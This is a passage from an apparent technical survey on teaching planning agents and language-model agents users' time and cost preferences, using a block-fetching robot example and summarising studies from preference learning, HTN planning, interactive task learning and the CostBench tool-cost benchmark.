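Here $k$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the cheaper plan. With $k = 1$ per second, a teacher with $w = 1$ picks the hand 95 percent of the time, because it is 3 seconds cheaper overall. A teacher with $w = 1.9$ picks it only 57 percent of the time. The probability that a teacher makes both of the choices above peaks at about 60 percent when $w = 1.5$ and falls to about 12 percent at $w = 0$ and 5 percent at $w = 3$. Values of $w$ outside the interval become unlikely but not impossible, and later choices can outweigh a mistaken one.

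### Comparing recorded runs

Christiano and colleagues applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person compares two clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent tries to produce behaviour the person prefers while asking for as few comparisons as possible. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) breaks the procedure into four phases. The agent acts and stores clips, a person or a program compares pairs of them, the software fits a reward to those comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward. The cycle repeats with the improved agent.

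The clips to compare can be chosen at random, but some pairs are more informative than others. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Christiano and colleagues trained several models of the person's preferences and asked about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. If one model of the block teacher had $w = 1.2$ and another $w = 1.8$, their predictions would differ for the 26-second route but match for the 23-second one, so the robot would ask about the 26-second route.

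The 2017 method assumes that people compare clips by the reward collected within them, which is doubtful when a clip stops before the job is done. Suppose the teacher cares only about time and watches two 11-second clips of the robot.

| Clip | Time in the clip | Time still needed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three steps of the hand method | 11 s | 1 s | 0 s |
| First two steps of the magnet method | 11 s | 7 s | 6 s |

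Both clips take 11 seconds, so a teacher who adds up the time within each clip has no preference. A teacher who knows how each run will continue prefers the first, because the choices in the second have already made the job 6 seconds longer than necessary. This loss is called regret, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare clips by their regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret fits a set of real human preferences better than summed reward does. Summed reward remains popular because it is simpler to learn and much research builds on it.

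*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the software treats their preferences as comparisons of total reward. The number it learns for each step is then an advantage, which leads to the right choice only while the costs stay the same. If the hand wears out and becomes slower than the magnet, a robot that had learned only the advantages would keep using its hand, while one that had learned the step times could update the hand's time and switch to the magnet.

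Comparing complete runs largely avoids the question. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes that the two theories make identical predictions when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and continue to the end of the run. Each plan's regret is then its total minus the best possible total, and subtracting the same number from both totals doesn't change how they compare. For a criterion such as total time, it therefore makes sense to show the teacher the whole job, even though that takes longer to watch.

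Some methods skip the reward. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* extends its step comparisons to complete trajectories by multiplying together the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in a run. Write $\pi(\tau)$ for the product, $\tau^+$ for the run the teacher preferred and $\tau^-$ for the other. The predicted chance of the teacher's choice is

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha + \pi(\tau^-)^\alpha}$$

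where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the robot uses its hand one time in five and otherwise uses the magnet, then with $\alpha = 1$ this gives the teacher's preference for the hand a chance of only 20 percent. Training raises that figure by making the robot use its hand more. But the robot never estimates $w$, so it has nothing to recalculate when the battery runs low.

### Improving the robot's proposals

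A teacher who can't demonstrate the best plan may still be able to improve a bad one. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, had a two-armed Baxter robot learn from such improvements at a mock grocery checkout. The robot proposed a trajectory for moving an item, and the user either accepted it or supplied a slightly better one. Users could click on the first trajectory in a ranked list that was better than the top-ranked one, or push the arm so that it passed through a better point.

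The robot scores a trajectory by multiplying each of its measured features by a weight and adding up the results. If $\phi(y)$ lists the features of the robot's trajectory and $\phi(\bar y)$ those of the user's, each correction changes the weights by the difference:

$$u \leftarrow u + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y)$$

On the block task, the features would be minus the time and minus the energy. Suppose the robot starts with weight only on time, and each correction moves the weights by a tenth of the difference in features between the teacher's plan and the robot's. The robot proposes the sprint, and the teacher replaces it with the hand method, which takes 2 seconds longer and uses 2 fewer units of energy.

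| Corrections so far | Weight on time | Weight on energy | Implied $w$ | Robot proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Sprint |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Sprint |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | Sprint |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Hand |

After three corrections, the robot proposes the hand method, and the robot's $w$ lies inside the interval found earlier. The teacher never had to give a number or show the best possible plan.

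Jain and colleagues prove that such partial improvements are enough. If every correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the best trajectory, the average shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound, the same rate as with perfect demonstrations. Corrections that close less than that fraction add a further term to the bound.

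The researchers tested the method by having an expert rate 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5, then checking how well the trajectories each program ranked highest matched those ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their method averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 0.57 for a planner with hand-written preferences. A program that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory scored 0.45 because it collected contradictory examples.

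Five people outside the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. They needed about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. On average, they rated their own robot's trajectories 3.8 out of 5 and other people's 3.6.

The features covered the arm's position, how much the item tilted or jerked, and how close it came to other objects. They included neither total time nor energy, so no number of corrections could have taught the robot to use less of either. The robot can learn a preference about a total only if the designer includes that total among the features.

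### Learning from the plans people carry out

Watching what people do takes even less of their time. Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, add a probability to each method in an HTN and treat more probable methods as preferred. In their example, a traveller takes the train 80 percent of the time and the bus 20 percent. The probability of a complete plan is the product of the probabilities of the methods used to build it.

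Their program learns both the methods and their probabilities from a list of plans, much as a linguist might infer a grammar from sentences. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring actions, replaces that pair with a new task throughout the plans, and repeats until it has accounted for every plan. Then it finds the most probable way to build each plan, counts how often each method occurs, and resets the probabilities to match. It repeats this second stage until the probabilities stop changing.

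People don't always do what they would prefer to do. A poor graduate student may prefer to travel by car but still walk almost everywhere. Suppose the robot's owner fetches ten blocks, eight by hand and two with the magnet, but somebody else had borrowed the magnet on seven of those occasions. The owner used the magnet two of the three times it was available, so anyone who looked only at the raw count of eight to two would wrongly conclude that the owner prefers to fetch blocks by hand.

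Li and colleagues correct for this by comparing each plan only with others that were available at the time, then linking the comparisons. If someone picks a plane three times as often as a train, and on other trips picks a train five times as often as a bicycle, the program infers that they would pick a plane 15 times as often as a bicycle, even if they never had to choose between those two.

The researchers tested the correction on simulated users whose favourite plans were usually unavailable. The program had to predict which of two plans the user preferred. Guessing would score 0 on average, and perfect answers would score 1. The correction raised the score from 0.342 to 0.847 in a package-delivery task and from 0.605 to 0.706 in a gold-mining task. With randomly generated users, the uncorrected program did slightly worse than guessing.

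The correction requires a record of what else the person could have done. It also assumes that people's preferences don't depend on which options are available, so it would give the wrong result for the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

A probabilistic HTN can express some preferences that a Markov reward can't. For the two-room job, one method could use the hand in both rooms and another could use the magnet in both, with no method that mixes them. Each would have a probability of one half. But the probabilities don't describe time or energy, so the robot has no basis for judging a new tool. The methods also can't have conditions, so they can't express a preference such as taking trains over planes only in Europe.

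Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of learning from observation in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*. An agent typically watches three demonstrations of a preference in a simulated home, then has to act on that preference in a different setting. They found that agents planned better when they first worked out the preference and then used it to plan. Of the test's 290 preferences, 80 are about the order of tasks, such as washing food before cooking it. An agent can satisfy these without keeping track of the total time.

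### Finding costs that explain the plans

An agent can look for action costs that would give people's plans the lowest total cost of any available, instead of recording how often people use a method. Morales, Pozanco and colleagues suggest this for navigation software in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (2024). The software could learn which roads drivers prefer from the routes they take, without data on any route's total cost to the driver.

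Sometimes no such costs exist. Suppose a driver goes from A to B by way of C, and on another day from A to C by way of B, although direct roads were available both times. For both routes to be cheapest, the costs must satisfy

$$c(AC) + c(CB) \le c(AB) \quad\text{and}\quad c(AB) + c(BC) \le c(AC)$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $c(CB) + c(BC) \le 0$, which is impossible because every action costs at least 1. Even a single plan is a problem if it contains a useless step, because removing that step always lowers the plan's total cost.

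Morales and colleagues therefore settle for making as many of the plans optimal as possible. For each plan, their program generates up to $k$ alternatives and requires the plan to cost no more than any of them. An optimiser finds costs that meet this requirement for as many plans as possible and, among those solutions, picks the one with the smallest sum.

With sets of ten plans, the program chose costs that made up to 81 percent of the plans optimal in a grid-navigation task and all of them optimal in a cocktail-mixing task. Setting every cost to 1 made 27 and 17 percent optimal. With 1,000 plans, the program lost nearly all of its advantage. Both approaches made 37 percent of the grid plans optimal, and for the cocktails the program reached 8 percent, compared with 6 percent when every cost was 1. The plans came from a planning program that listed 100 for each problem, so many of them conflicted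 or contained useless steps. A single person's plans might be easier to explain.

Even when suitable costs exist, they may reveal little about the person. On the block task, the program could explain the hand method by giving every action a cost of 1. The hand and magnet methods would then both cost 4, and the hand method would count as optimal because no plan has a lower cost. The researchers also describe a stricter version, in which only the observed plans may be optimal. This version would raise the cost of one magnet step to 2, but it could be any of the four steps, and the costs would still not show whether the teacher was saving time or energy.

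### Advice that comes with a reason

A teacher who prefers to comment on steps can also say what they hope a step will lead to. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) describe a driver who wants to take road Y for its view of a canyon, while the navigation device would choose the shorter road X. If the driver says only "take Y", the device takes Y but returns to X as soon as it can. If the driver adds that they want to see the canyon, the device stays on Y until the canyon and then returns to X.

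The reason gives the agent an inequality, as the choice between the hand and the magnet did. Suppose a lottery offers a one-in-four chance of a large prize, a one-in-two chance of a small one and otherwise nothing. If a player says they are playing for the large prize, then a quarter of its value must exceed half the value of the small one, so the large prize is worth more than twice as much to them. The agent keeps every reward function consistent with the information it has received, then picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across those functions.

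In simulations on randomly generated problems, giving reasons for the advice helped a lot when the user gave all of it at once, an average of about 17 pieces. Reasons made no difference when the user gave one piece at a time and saw the agent's revised policy after each. Fewer than ten pieces given one at a time also worked better than a single batch without reasons. On a grid, reasons added nothing because it was already obvious that someone moving towards the goal hopes to reach the next square.

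The reason has to be a situation that the step might lead to directly, such as a view of a canyon. A lower cost for the whole trip doesn't qualify unless the situation includes the money spent so far, and even then the agent learns the total only when the trip is nearly over.

### Turning the preference back into rules for steps

An agent that knows $w$ can compare any plans it has time to build. It can store what it learned as advice about steps, so that it doesn't have to build all the plans again for every job. PIPP, Upal and Elio's program that retraces a user's plan decision by decision, does this with a formula for plan quality that it is given in advance.

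PIPP adds up the time and cost of each plan while leaving the details of the starting situation as unknowns. Suppose the magnet lies $m$ metres from the robot and picking it up takes 1 second per metre, so the magnet method takes $15 + m$ seconds. The hand method is better when

$$12 + 7w < 15 + m + 4w, \quad\text{or}\quad m > 3w - 3$$

With $w = 1.5$, the robot should use its hand if the magnet is more than 1.5 metres away. Upal and Elio call such an inequality a betterness condition. Working one out takes little effort, because the effort grows only with the lengths of the two plans and the number of quantities to add up. The robot can attach the condition to either of two rules.

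| | Local rule | Global rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The robot is choosing this step and $m > 1.5$ | $m > 1.5$ and the starting situation suits both complete plans |
| What to do | Drive to the table instead of picking up the magnet | Carry out all four hand steps instead of all four magnet steps |

The local rule is more general than the stored four-step sequence. If the block is in a drawer, the robot has to open the drawer first, so the sequence no longer fits, but the robot can still follow the advice to drive to the table.

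The local rule can also mislead, because it was right only in combination with the later choices. Suppose that once the robot reaches the table, its default is to fit a suction cup, which takes 14 seconds and 5 units. The complete plan then takes 20 seconds and 7 units, which totals 30.5 at $w = 1.5$. With the magnet 3 metres away, the magnet method would have totalled 24. The global rule prevents this by fixing the later decisions too. When a local and a global rule compare the same number of alternatives, PIPP uses the global one.

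Even a global rule can fail when the robot has more than one goal. If two metal blocks lie side by side, the magnet might lift both in one trip, while the hand needs two trips. Upal and Elio warn that their conditions guarantee the better plan only for a goal pursued on its own. They suggest also storing examples with several goals when those goals interfere with each other.

The PIPP experiment used only global rules, on randomly generated delivery problems in which a package could travel between cities by truck or plane. PIPP found a better plan than a similar planner without quality rules on 14 percent of the test problems after 10 training problems, and on 37 percent after 40. It never found a worse plan, and it took only slightly longer to plan. However, the published quality formula gives higher scores to plans that take longer, which may be a misprint. The experiment therefore shows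 that PIPP can learn to follow a formula, but it is weaker evidence that PIPP saves time.

An alternative is to let the planner finish and then repair the result. Upal (1999), in *Learning Rewrite Rules to Improve Plan Quality*, points out that planners that refine a partial plan often lack the information about the current situation needed to judge the plan's quality. That information is available once the plan is finished, so a program can learn to replace parts of the plan with better ones. But Upal and Elio (2000), in *Learning Rewrite Rules versus Search Control Rules to Improve Plan Quality*, found that rules for guiding the planner's choices worked better than rules for rewriting finished plans.

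If $w$ rises to 3, a robot that has kept the formula can recalculate the condition as $m > 6$. SCOPE, another planner, learned only from examples of an expert's decisions. Upal and Elio note that its rules can give wrong guidance when the user's goals change, because the rules don't include the original goals.

### Wrong conclusions from correct choices

The robot estimated $w$ by assuming that the teacher adds time to a fixed multiple of energy. Suppose the teacher instead wants the fastest plan that uses no more than 8 units of energy. They would choose the hand over the magnet because the hand is faster, and the hand over the sprint because the sprint uses 9 units. The robot concluded from these same two choices that $w$ was between 1 and 2.

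The difference shows when the robot finds a gentler way to use its hand that takes 13 seconds and 5 units. It expects the teacher to prefer this plan, since saving 2 units is worth 1 extra second at any $w$ above 0.5. The teacher with the limit prefers the original 12-second plan. More choices between plans that use less than 8 units would reveal the mistake, but a robot that considers only weighted sums has no reason to ask for them.

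The teacher may also care about something the robot doesn't measure. If the magnet hums loudly, a teacher who chooses the hand may be avoiding the noise, and $w$ could be well above 2.

The robot's figures for time and energy also have to be right. Suppose it estimates that the magnet method takes 15 seconds, but the teacher knows from experience that it takes 18. When the teacher chooses the hand over the magnet, the robot infers that $12 + 7w < 15 + 4w$, so $w < 1$. When the teacher chooses the hand over the sprint, the robot still infers that $w > 1$. No value of $w$ satisfies both, and the robot may conclude that the teacher is inconsistent, although the only error is in its own time estimate for the magnet.

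Errors on the teacher's side can be harder to detect. A teacher who compares videos of the three plans can see how long each takes but not how much battery it uses. They may pick the sprint every time, and the robot will infer that they don't mind using energy. Showing both totals next to each video would let the teacher weigh time against energy, as the robot assumes they are already doing.

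## Instructing the agent to use a complete method

A teacher who already knows that the hand is quicker can tell the robot once, "Use your hand, not the magnet," instead of comparing pairs of plans until the robot works it out. The robot can follow this instruction only if it stores its methods separately and can tell which one the teacher means. It also needs a rule that makes it stick to that method, because picking up the magnet will still look 3 seconds quicker at the first step.

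An HTN planner already has a rule that keeps it to one method, because once it has picked a method, the other method's steps are no longer options. A robot that ranks its operators afresh at every step has no such rule, so its teacher may have to repeat the preference each time, but the robot can combine steps from different methods.

### Who chooses the method

In some systems, the designer fixes the method in advance. For example, a method-based knowledge acquisition tool is a program that interviews an expert to build an expert system, and it always uses the same problem-solving method. A tool for diagnosis might always list the possible causes, pick a test and rule causes out. The expert supplies the causes and tests and never has to explain what to do next, but can't change the method. A doctor who wants to try cheap tests first can do so only if the designer included a place to enter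 the cost of each test.

*Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) lets the user make this choice. Strategic advice is a recommendation about how to accomplish a goal, and the planner treats it as a constraint. Myers's algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns follows the advice and it finds such a plan whenever one exists.

Users don't need to know the names of the planner's operators. *Domain Metatheories* (Myers, 2000) describes a travel planner whose designer labels each operator with features, such as air, land or water. The user can then tell the planner to use, or not to use, one kind of activity during another. One example is "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart," which the planner applies to every leg of the trip. If a designer labelled both the ordinary hand method and the sprint "by hand", one piece of advice would cover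 both.

When no plan satisfies all the advice, the 1996 algorithm returns nothing. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) offers two alternatives. In soft enforcement, the planner favours choices that fit the advice but may disregard some of it. The other searches for a subset of the advice that the planner can satisfy in full.

The travel planner also has rankings that seem able to express a preference for speed or low cost. It ranks air above land and land above water for time, and land above air and air above water for affordability. However, Myers notes that nobody had yet explored using these rankings as advice. A user could forbid layovers of more than 90 minutes but couldn't ask for the shortest trip.

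Even as advice, the rankings would not reliably produce the shortest trip, because they don't change with distance. Suppose a 150-mile journey takes two and a half hours by train and four hours by air, including three hours at and around the airports. Air would still rank first for time. The advice about 200 miles avoids this mistake, but only because the user already knew that short flights waste time.

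### Ranking methods in a formula

A teacher who says "use your hand" may mean "if you can". Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2009), in *HTN Planning with Preferences*, let users write preferences that the planner tries to satisfy but may violate. They extended PDDL3, a standard language for describing planning problems, so that a preference can refer to a method by name. This is one of their examples:

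```
(preference p3
  (imply (close origin dest)
         (sometime (initiate (by-rail-trans)))))
```

In English, it reads "If the origin and the destination are close, then at some point start the method called by-rail-trans." The instruction to the block robot would be shorter because it has no condition: `(sometime (initiate (by-hand)))`.

The user also sets a penalty for violating each preference, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is 40 for using the magnet and 20 for leaving the lights on, the robot will leave the lights on when that is the only way to avoid using the magnet.

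Sohrabi and colleagues decided against writing preferences into the methods themselves. A traveller might want to pay for a rental car with a credit card that includes insurance, and for a flight with one that earns bonus points. Both tasks use the same payment step, so a preference stored with that step couldn't specify a different card for each. Keeping preferences separate also lets people with different preferences share the same methods.

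The planner finds one complete plan quickly and then searches for better ones, dropping any partial plan that can't beat the best so far. Sohrabi and colleagues compared it with the two planners that had done best on preferences at the 2006 International Planning Competition. With an hour for each problem, their best version found a plan at least as good as any other planner's on 71 of 81 problems. The two competitors did so on 21 and 13. But they had to plan without an HTN, so part of the advantage came from the methods people had written for the new planner.

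Only 18 further problems used the new preferences about tasks and methods. On these, the researchers compared two versions of their planner, and the last plan found scored 13 percent better on average than the first. The test shows that the planner can satisfy such preferences better by searching longer, but it wasn't designed to show whether people state preferences that save time.

With these formulas, the user also has to know which method is faster. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the last plan found by a completed search is the best one, provided the score depends only on the violated preferences and the number of steps. Using the hand and using the magnet both take four steps, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the hand until the teacher asked for it.

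In a related language, the user ranks alternatives with numbers instead of setting penalties. Sohrabi and McIlraith (2008), in *On Planning with Preferences in HTN*, give this example, slightly simplified here:

$$\text{apply}(\textit{by-car})\,[0] \;\gg\; \text{apply}(\textit{by-flight})\,[0.4]$$

The user would rather go by car than fly, so flying has a dissatisfaction score of 0.4, where zero is ideal. The score measures dissatisfaction, not hours or dollars. The researchers compared their planner with a program that found the best plan by listing every possible one. With 15 minutes per problem, the listing program ran out of time on 6 of 24 problems. The new planner solved all 24, taking about four minutes on the slowest.

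*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) shows how a user of the language on which this one is based can express that she is in a hurry. Claire wants dinner soon, so she scores takeaway 0, cooking with what is in the house 0.2, eating at a restaurant 0.7, and cooking after a trip to the shops 0.9, where lower is better. Claire has estimated the waiting times herself, and the planner receives only the ranking. If the takeaway is running an hour late and the restaurant has a free table, the planner will still order the takeaway.

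### Asking about methods only when unsure

Writing preferences in advance means guessing which choices the planner will face. In *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018), the planner asks about a method when it reaches a choice it is unsure about.

At each task, the planner tries out every applicable method for a fixed number of steps. For method $m$, let $L_m$ be the length of the resulting plan and $D_m$ the number of goals still to achieve. Let $A_m$ be the number of the expert's preferences in favour of the method minus the number against it. The method's score and its probability are

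$$S_m = \frac{1}{D_m} + \frac{1}{L_m} + A_m, \qquad p(m) = \frac{e^{S_m}}{\sum_x e^{S_x}}$$

The planner then measures its uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, $U = \sum_m p(m)\log\frac{1}{p(m)}$, which is highest when all the methods are equally probable. If $U$ is above 0.5, the planner asks the expert, who answers with a rule specifying which methods to prefer or reject for a task and under what conditions. The planner scores the methods again, tries the most probable one first, and goes back to the others if that fails.

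Suppose the block robot looks two steps ahead. Under either method, it has taken two steps and has one goal left, so both methods score 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The table, which uses natural logarithms, shows how two possible answers change these scores.

| Teacher's answer | Hand score | Magnet score | Probability of hand | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| "Use your hand" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 0.58 |
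| "Use your hand, not the magnet" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.37 |

The shorter answer leaves the uncertainty above 0.5, so the robot will ask again on the next fetch, which it won't need to do after the longer answer.

Das and colleagues tested the planner on 190 problems in 12 domains, including Blocks World, the card game Freecell and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with a 10-minute limit. They compared it with planners that received all their preferences in advance, asked for them at random moments, or had none. In every domain, the planner that asked when unsure solved the most problems and produced the shortest plans on average.

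Its questions were also better targeted. The preferences they elicited changed the planner's decision in 86.88 percent of the choices where they applied, compared with 77.17 percent for preferences given in advance. Advance preferences could still produce good plans when useful advice was easy to think of. In Towers of Hanoi, advice to avoid empty pegs where possible led to plans of nearly the same length. In Depots, which involves moving and stacking crates, advance preferences led to especially long plans on two problems.

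One of the researchers played the expert throughout, so the results don't show how well other people would answer. Das and colleagues also assume that the expert is right. Because the planner counts steps instead of seconds, it may not ask about a method that has few steps but is slow. It shares this limitation with the agent that asks for help only when it is stuck.

### Teaching whole tasks to Rosie

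Rosie, a later agent built on Soar, the same software framework as Huffman's robot, learns methods in conversation, whereas the planners above need someone to write them first. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (2018), Mininger and Laird describe a lesson that begins when the instructor tells Rosie to discard a soda can. Rosie asks what the goal is and learns that the can should be in the garbage. It asks what to do next, and the instructor tells it to pick up the can. Rosie then works out for itself that it should approach the garbage and drop the can in.

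Afterwards, Rosie replays the task in simulation, works out why each step helped, and stores rules that also apply to other objects. For tasks with no final situation to aim for, such as leading a tour of a building, Rosie stores the steps themselves as a series of subgoals. It can learn either kind of task from one lesson.

A teacher could choose a method by teaching "hand-fetch" and "magnet-fetch" as separate tasks and later using the verb for the one they want. In the 2018 version of Rosie, this was the only way to teach variations, because the agent couldn't attach two procedures to one verb. The teacher also couldn't correct a procedure after teaching it, so replacing a slow one meant teaching a new task.

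Rosie could not accept a preference for speed or low cost as such. Mininger and Laird list "maximizing some quantity" among the kinds of tasks it couldn't handle. When it knew the goal and planned its own steps, it looked for a way to reach the goal but didn't compare how long different ways would take in total.

Later versions of Rosie accept more kinds of instruction. In Mininger's dissertation, *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning*, Rosie learns a standard version of a task and can then combine it with time constraints, conditions or loops without another lesson. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022), Rosie learns to patrol a simulated barracks, a task with both branches and loops.

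Conditions help with the choice of method, since a teacher can tell the agent to use the magnet only when the battery is low. Time constraints help less. A limit of 20 seconds on fetching the block allows both the 12-second method and the 18-second one, and a limit of 15 seconds works only if the teacher already knows that some method can meet it.

Rosie's conversations could also be awkward. *VAL* (2023) reproduces a tic-tac-toe lesson in which the user names a move, Rosie asks for its "verb and parameter arguments", and the user has to reply "move 1 to 2". The paper introduces a system that uses GPT language models to interpret the teacher's words, so a teacher can refer to a method without knowing what the agent calls it.

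### Written skills and plan approval

Users of language-model agents can write a method in ordinary prose. Many agents now accept "skills", which are files containing a name, a short description of when to use the skill, and the procedure. These correspond roughly to an HTN method's name, preconditions and subtasks. The agent reads the descriptions first and opens a skill's full file when its description fits the task.

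The main difference is how strictly the agent must follow the procedure. An HTN planner can't add a step that its methods don't allow, while a language model reads the procedure as text and may skip or change a step. Such changes are useful when the procedure doesn't quite fit, but the model may also abandon the chosen method during a long task. After ChatGPT proposes the steps for a task, Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner checks that the task's intended effects hold, whereas the writer of a skill has to ask for such a check.

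A skill can include the criterion for choosing a method as well as the method itself. Someone could write "fetch blocks by hand", or they could list the time and energy each method takes and ask the agent to pick the one with the lower total. The second version stays correct when the battery runs low, provided the figures are right and the agent adds them up.

Many coding agents can also write a plan and wait for the user to approve it before they change anything. The user then makes one decision about the whole plan instead of one for each command. This suits a preference about total time or cost much better than approving single actions does, but only if the plan shows the totals. The hand and magnet plans have the same number of steps, so a bare list of steps would not show that the magnet plan takes 6 seconds more than necessary.

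A user who sees only one plan also has nothing to compare it with. Myers describes a way to generate alternatives that differ in more than small details. To make two travel plans, the planner splits its rankings for affordability and comfort into a high half and a low half, then favours cheap, basic options in one plan and expensive, comfortable ones in the other. Applying the same technique to time and cost would let the user compare a fast plan with a cheap one. But the planner favours the better-ranked option at each choice without adding up the whole trip, so the agent would still need to calculate both totals before showing the plans.

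### What a question costs

Asking about a whole method takes fewer questions than asking about each step. Suppose the block robot doesn't know which method is faster and picks one at random. It wastes 6 seconds half the time, or 3 seconds per fetch on average. If each question takes 5 seconds of the teacher's time, one question about the method has saved more time than it took by the second fetch. Four questions, one for each step, take 20 seconds and don't save that much until the seventh.

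*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called COIL that makes this kind of calculation for a series of jobs. In the main experiment with a real robot, the robot and a person sorted objects from a conveyor belt into bins. At first, the robot didn't know the person's preferences, such as which bin each object belonged in and whether to hold a mug by the handle or the rim. For each object, the robot could choose among four actions.

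| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do the job itself | 10 |
| Ask what the person prefers | 20 |
| Ask the person to do the job | 50 |
| Ask the person to teach it the skill | 100 |

If a type of object appears $n$ times, leaving it to the person costs $50n$. Having the robot learn the skill and the preference, then do the job alone, costs $120 + 10n$. The two costs are equal at $n = 3$, so the robot should learn to handle types of object that will appear more than three times and leave the rest to the person.

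This has the same structure as the facility location problem, in which a company decides where to build warehouses. A warehouse is expensive to open but can then serve many customers cheaply, just as a skill is expensive to teach but can then be used for many later jobs. COIL can therefore use existing fast algorithms for that problem. Before asking about a preference, COIL calculates what the remaining jobs would cost after each possible answer. It asks only if the expected saving is at least as large as the cost of the question.

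The researchers compared COIL with C-ADL, a planner that also decides which skills to learn but asks about a preference whenever its confidence is low. The results are averages over four runs of 20 objects each.

| | COIL | C-ADL |
|---|---|---|
| Preference questions | 1.5 | 14 |
| Skills taught | 1 | 2 |
| Jobs done by the person | 12.25 | 9.75 |
| Jobs done by the robot | 6.25 | 8.25 |
| Total cost | 870 | 1,075 |

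COIL asked 12.5 fewer questions than C-ADL, which saved 250 points, more than the 205-point difference in total cost. C-ADL often asked how the person wanted an object handled and then left that object to the person anyway. The planner of Das and colleagues could waste questions in a similar way, since it also asks whenever it is uncertain, even if the answer would not save enough to justify the interruption.

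In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn to pick up a shiny white mug. COIL stopped requesting lessons after the first one and assigned all the mugs to the person, at a total cost of 1,280. C-ADL continued to request lessons.

COIL's benefit depends on costs that the researchers set themselves instead of measuring people's effort. In a simulated grid world where teaching a skill cost only 50, COIL and three other planners all had the same average cost. COIL also needs to be given the upcoming jobs in advance, and it assumes that people's preferences stay the same.

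### When the instruction no longer fits

An instruction to use the hand is right only while $w$, the teacher's weight on energy, stays below 2. Like a label on a single step, the instruction doesn't include this condition. The teacher needs to give one instruction instead of four, but must remember to withdraw it when the battery runs low.

The teacher may also be wrong about which method is faster. Someone who sees the robot reach for the magnet in 3 seconds might tell it to use the magnet every time, and it would lose 6 seconds on every fetch. Instructing the robot to use a complete method makes it repeat the teacher's mistake consistently instead of correcting it.

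Sticking to one method can also rule out a good combination of two. Suppose the robot has driven to the table and lowered its arm, which takes 11 seconds, and finds that the block is too greasy to grip. A spare magnet is lying on the table. Picking it up, lowering it and letting it grip would take another 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 seconds, for a total of 21. A robot that can only switch between complete methods would have to go back and start the magnet method from the beginning, for a total of at least 29 seconds, not counting the drive back. A robot that ranks its operators at every step could combine the two, because it isn't tied to either method.

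A robot that keeps the time and energy totals for its methods can avoid some of these losses. It can use the instruction as evidence about $w$, like any other choice between two whole plans, and it can notice when the facts behind the instruction have changed. If the block is wet and the hand will need 30 seconds instead of 12, the robot can report both times before it starts and ask whether it should still use its hand.

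## Training language-model agents to save time and money

A user can ask a language-model agent to save time or money with an instruction such as "finish within the hour" or "spend as little as you can". This requires no training and no labels on individual steps. It works only if the agent adds up the total time or money each plan would take before choosing one. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure how often agents do this.

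### Asking for the cheapest plan

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks of five to eight steps. The agents called tools, which are programs for jobs such as searching for hotels. Each step had its own tool, priced between 15 and 25 units. Other tools did several consecutive steps at once, for slightly more or less than the combined price of the separate tools. The agents saw every price and had to complete the task at the lowest total price. The prices below are invented.

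| Tool | Steps it does | Price | Price per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| D | 1 and 2 | 35 | 17.5 |
| E | 2 and 3 | 34 | 17 |

An agent that always chooses the lowest price per step starts with D and then has to pay for C, for a total of 57. The cheapest plan is A followed by E, which totals 54. As with the magnet, the first choice that looks better leads to a worse plan. If there is a tool for every stretch of consecutive steps except the whole job, there are 15 ways to do five steps and 127 ways to do eight.

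The next table shows how often each model's tool calls matched the cheapest plan exactly.

| | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Lowest average price at each step | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Models that wrote out more of the possible plans before choosing tended to score higher. When prices changed partway through a task without warning, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan only 34.9 percent of the time in the hardest setting. All these models are more than a year old, so newer ones may well do better. An agent that can write code could also solve the problem exactly with a few lines that apply the Bellman equation to the price list.

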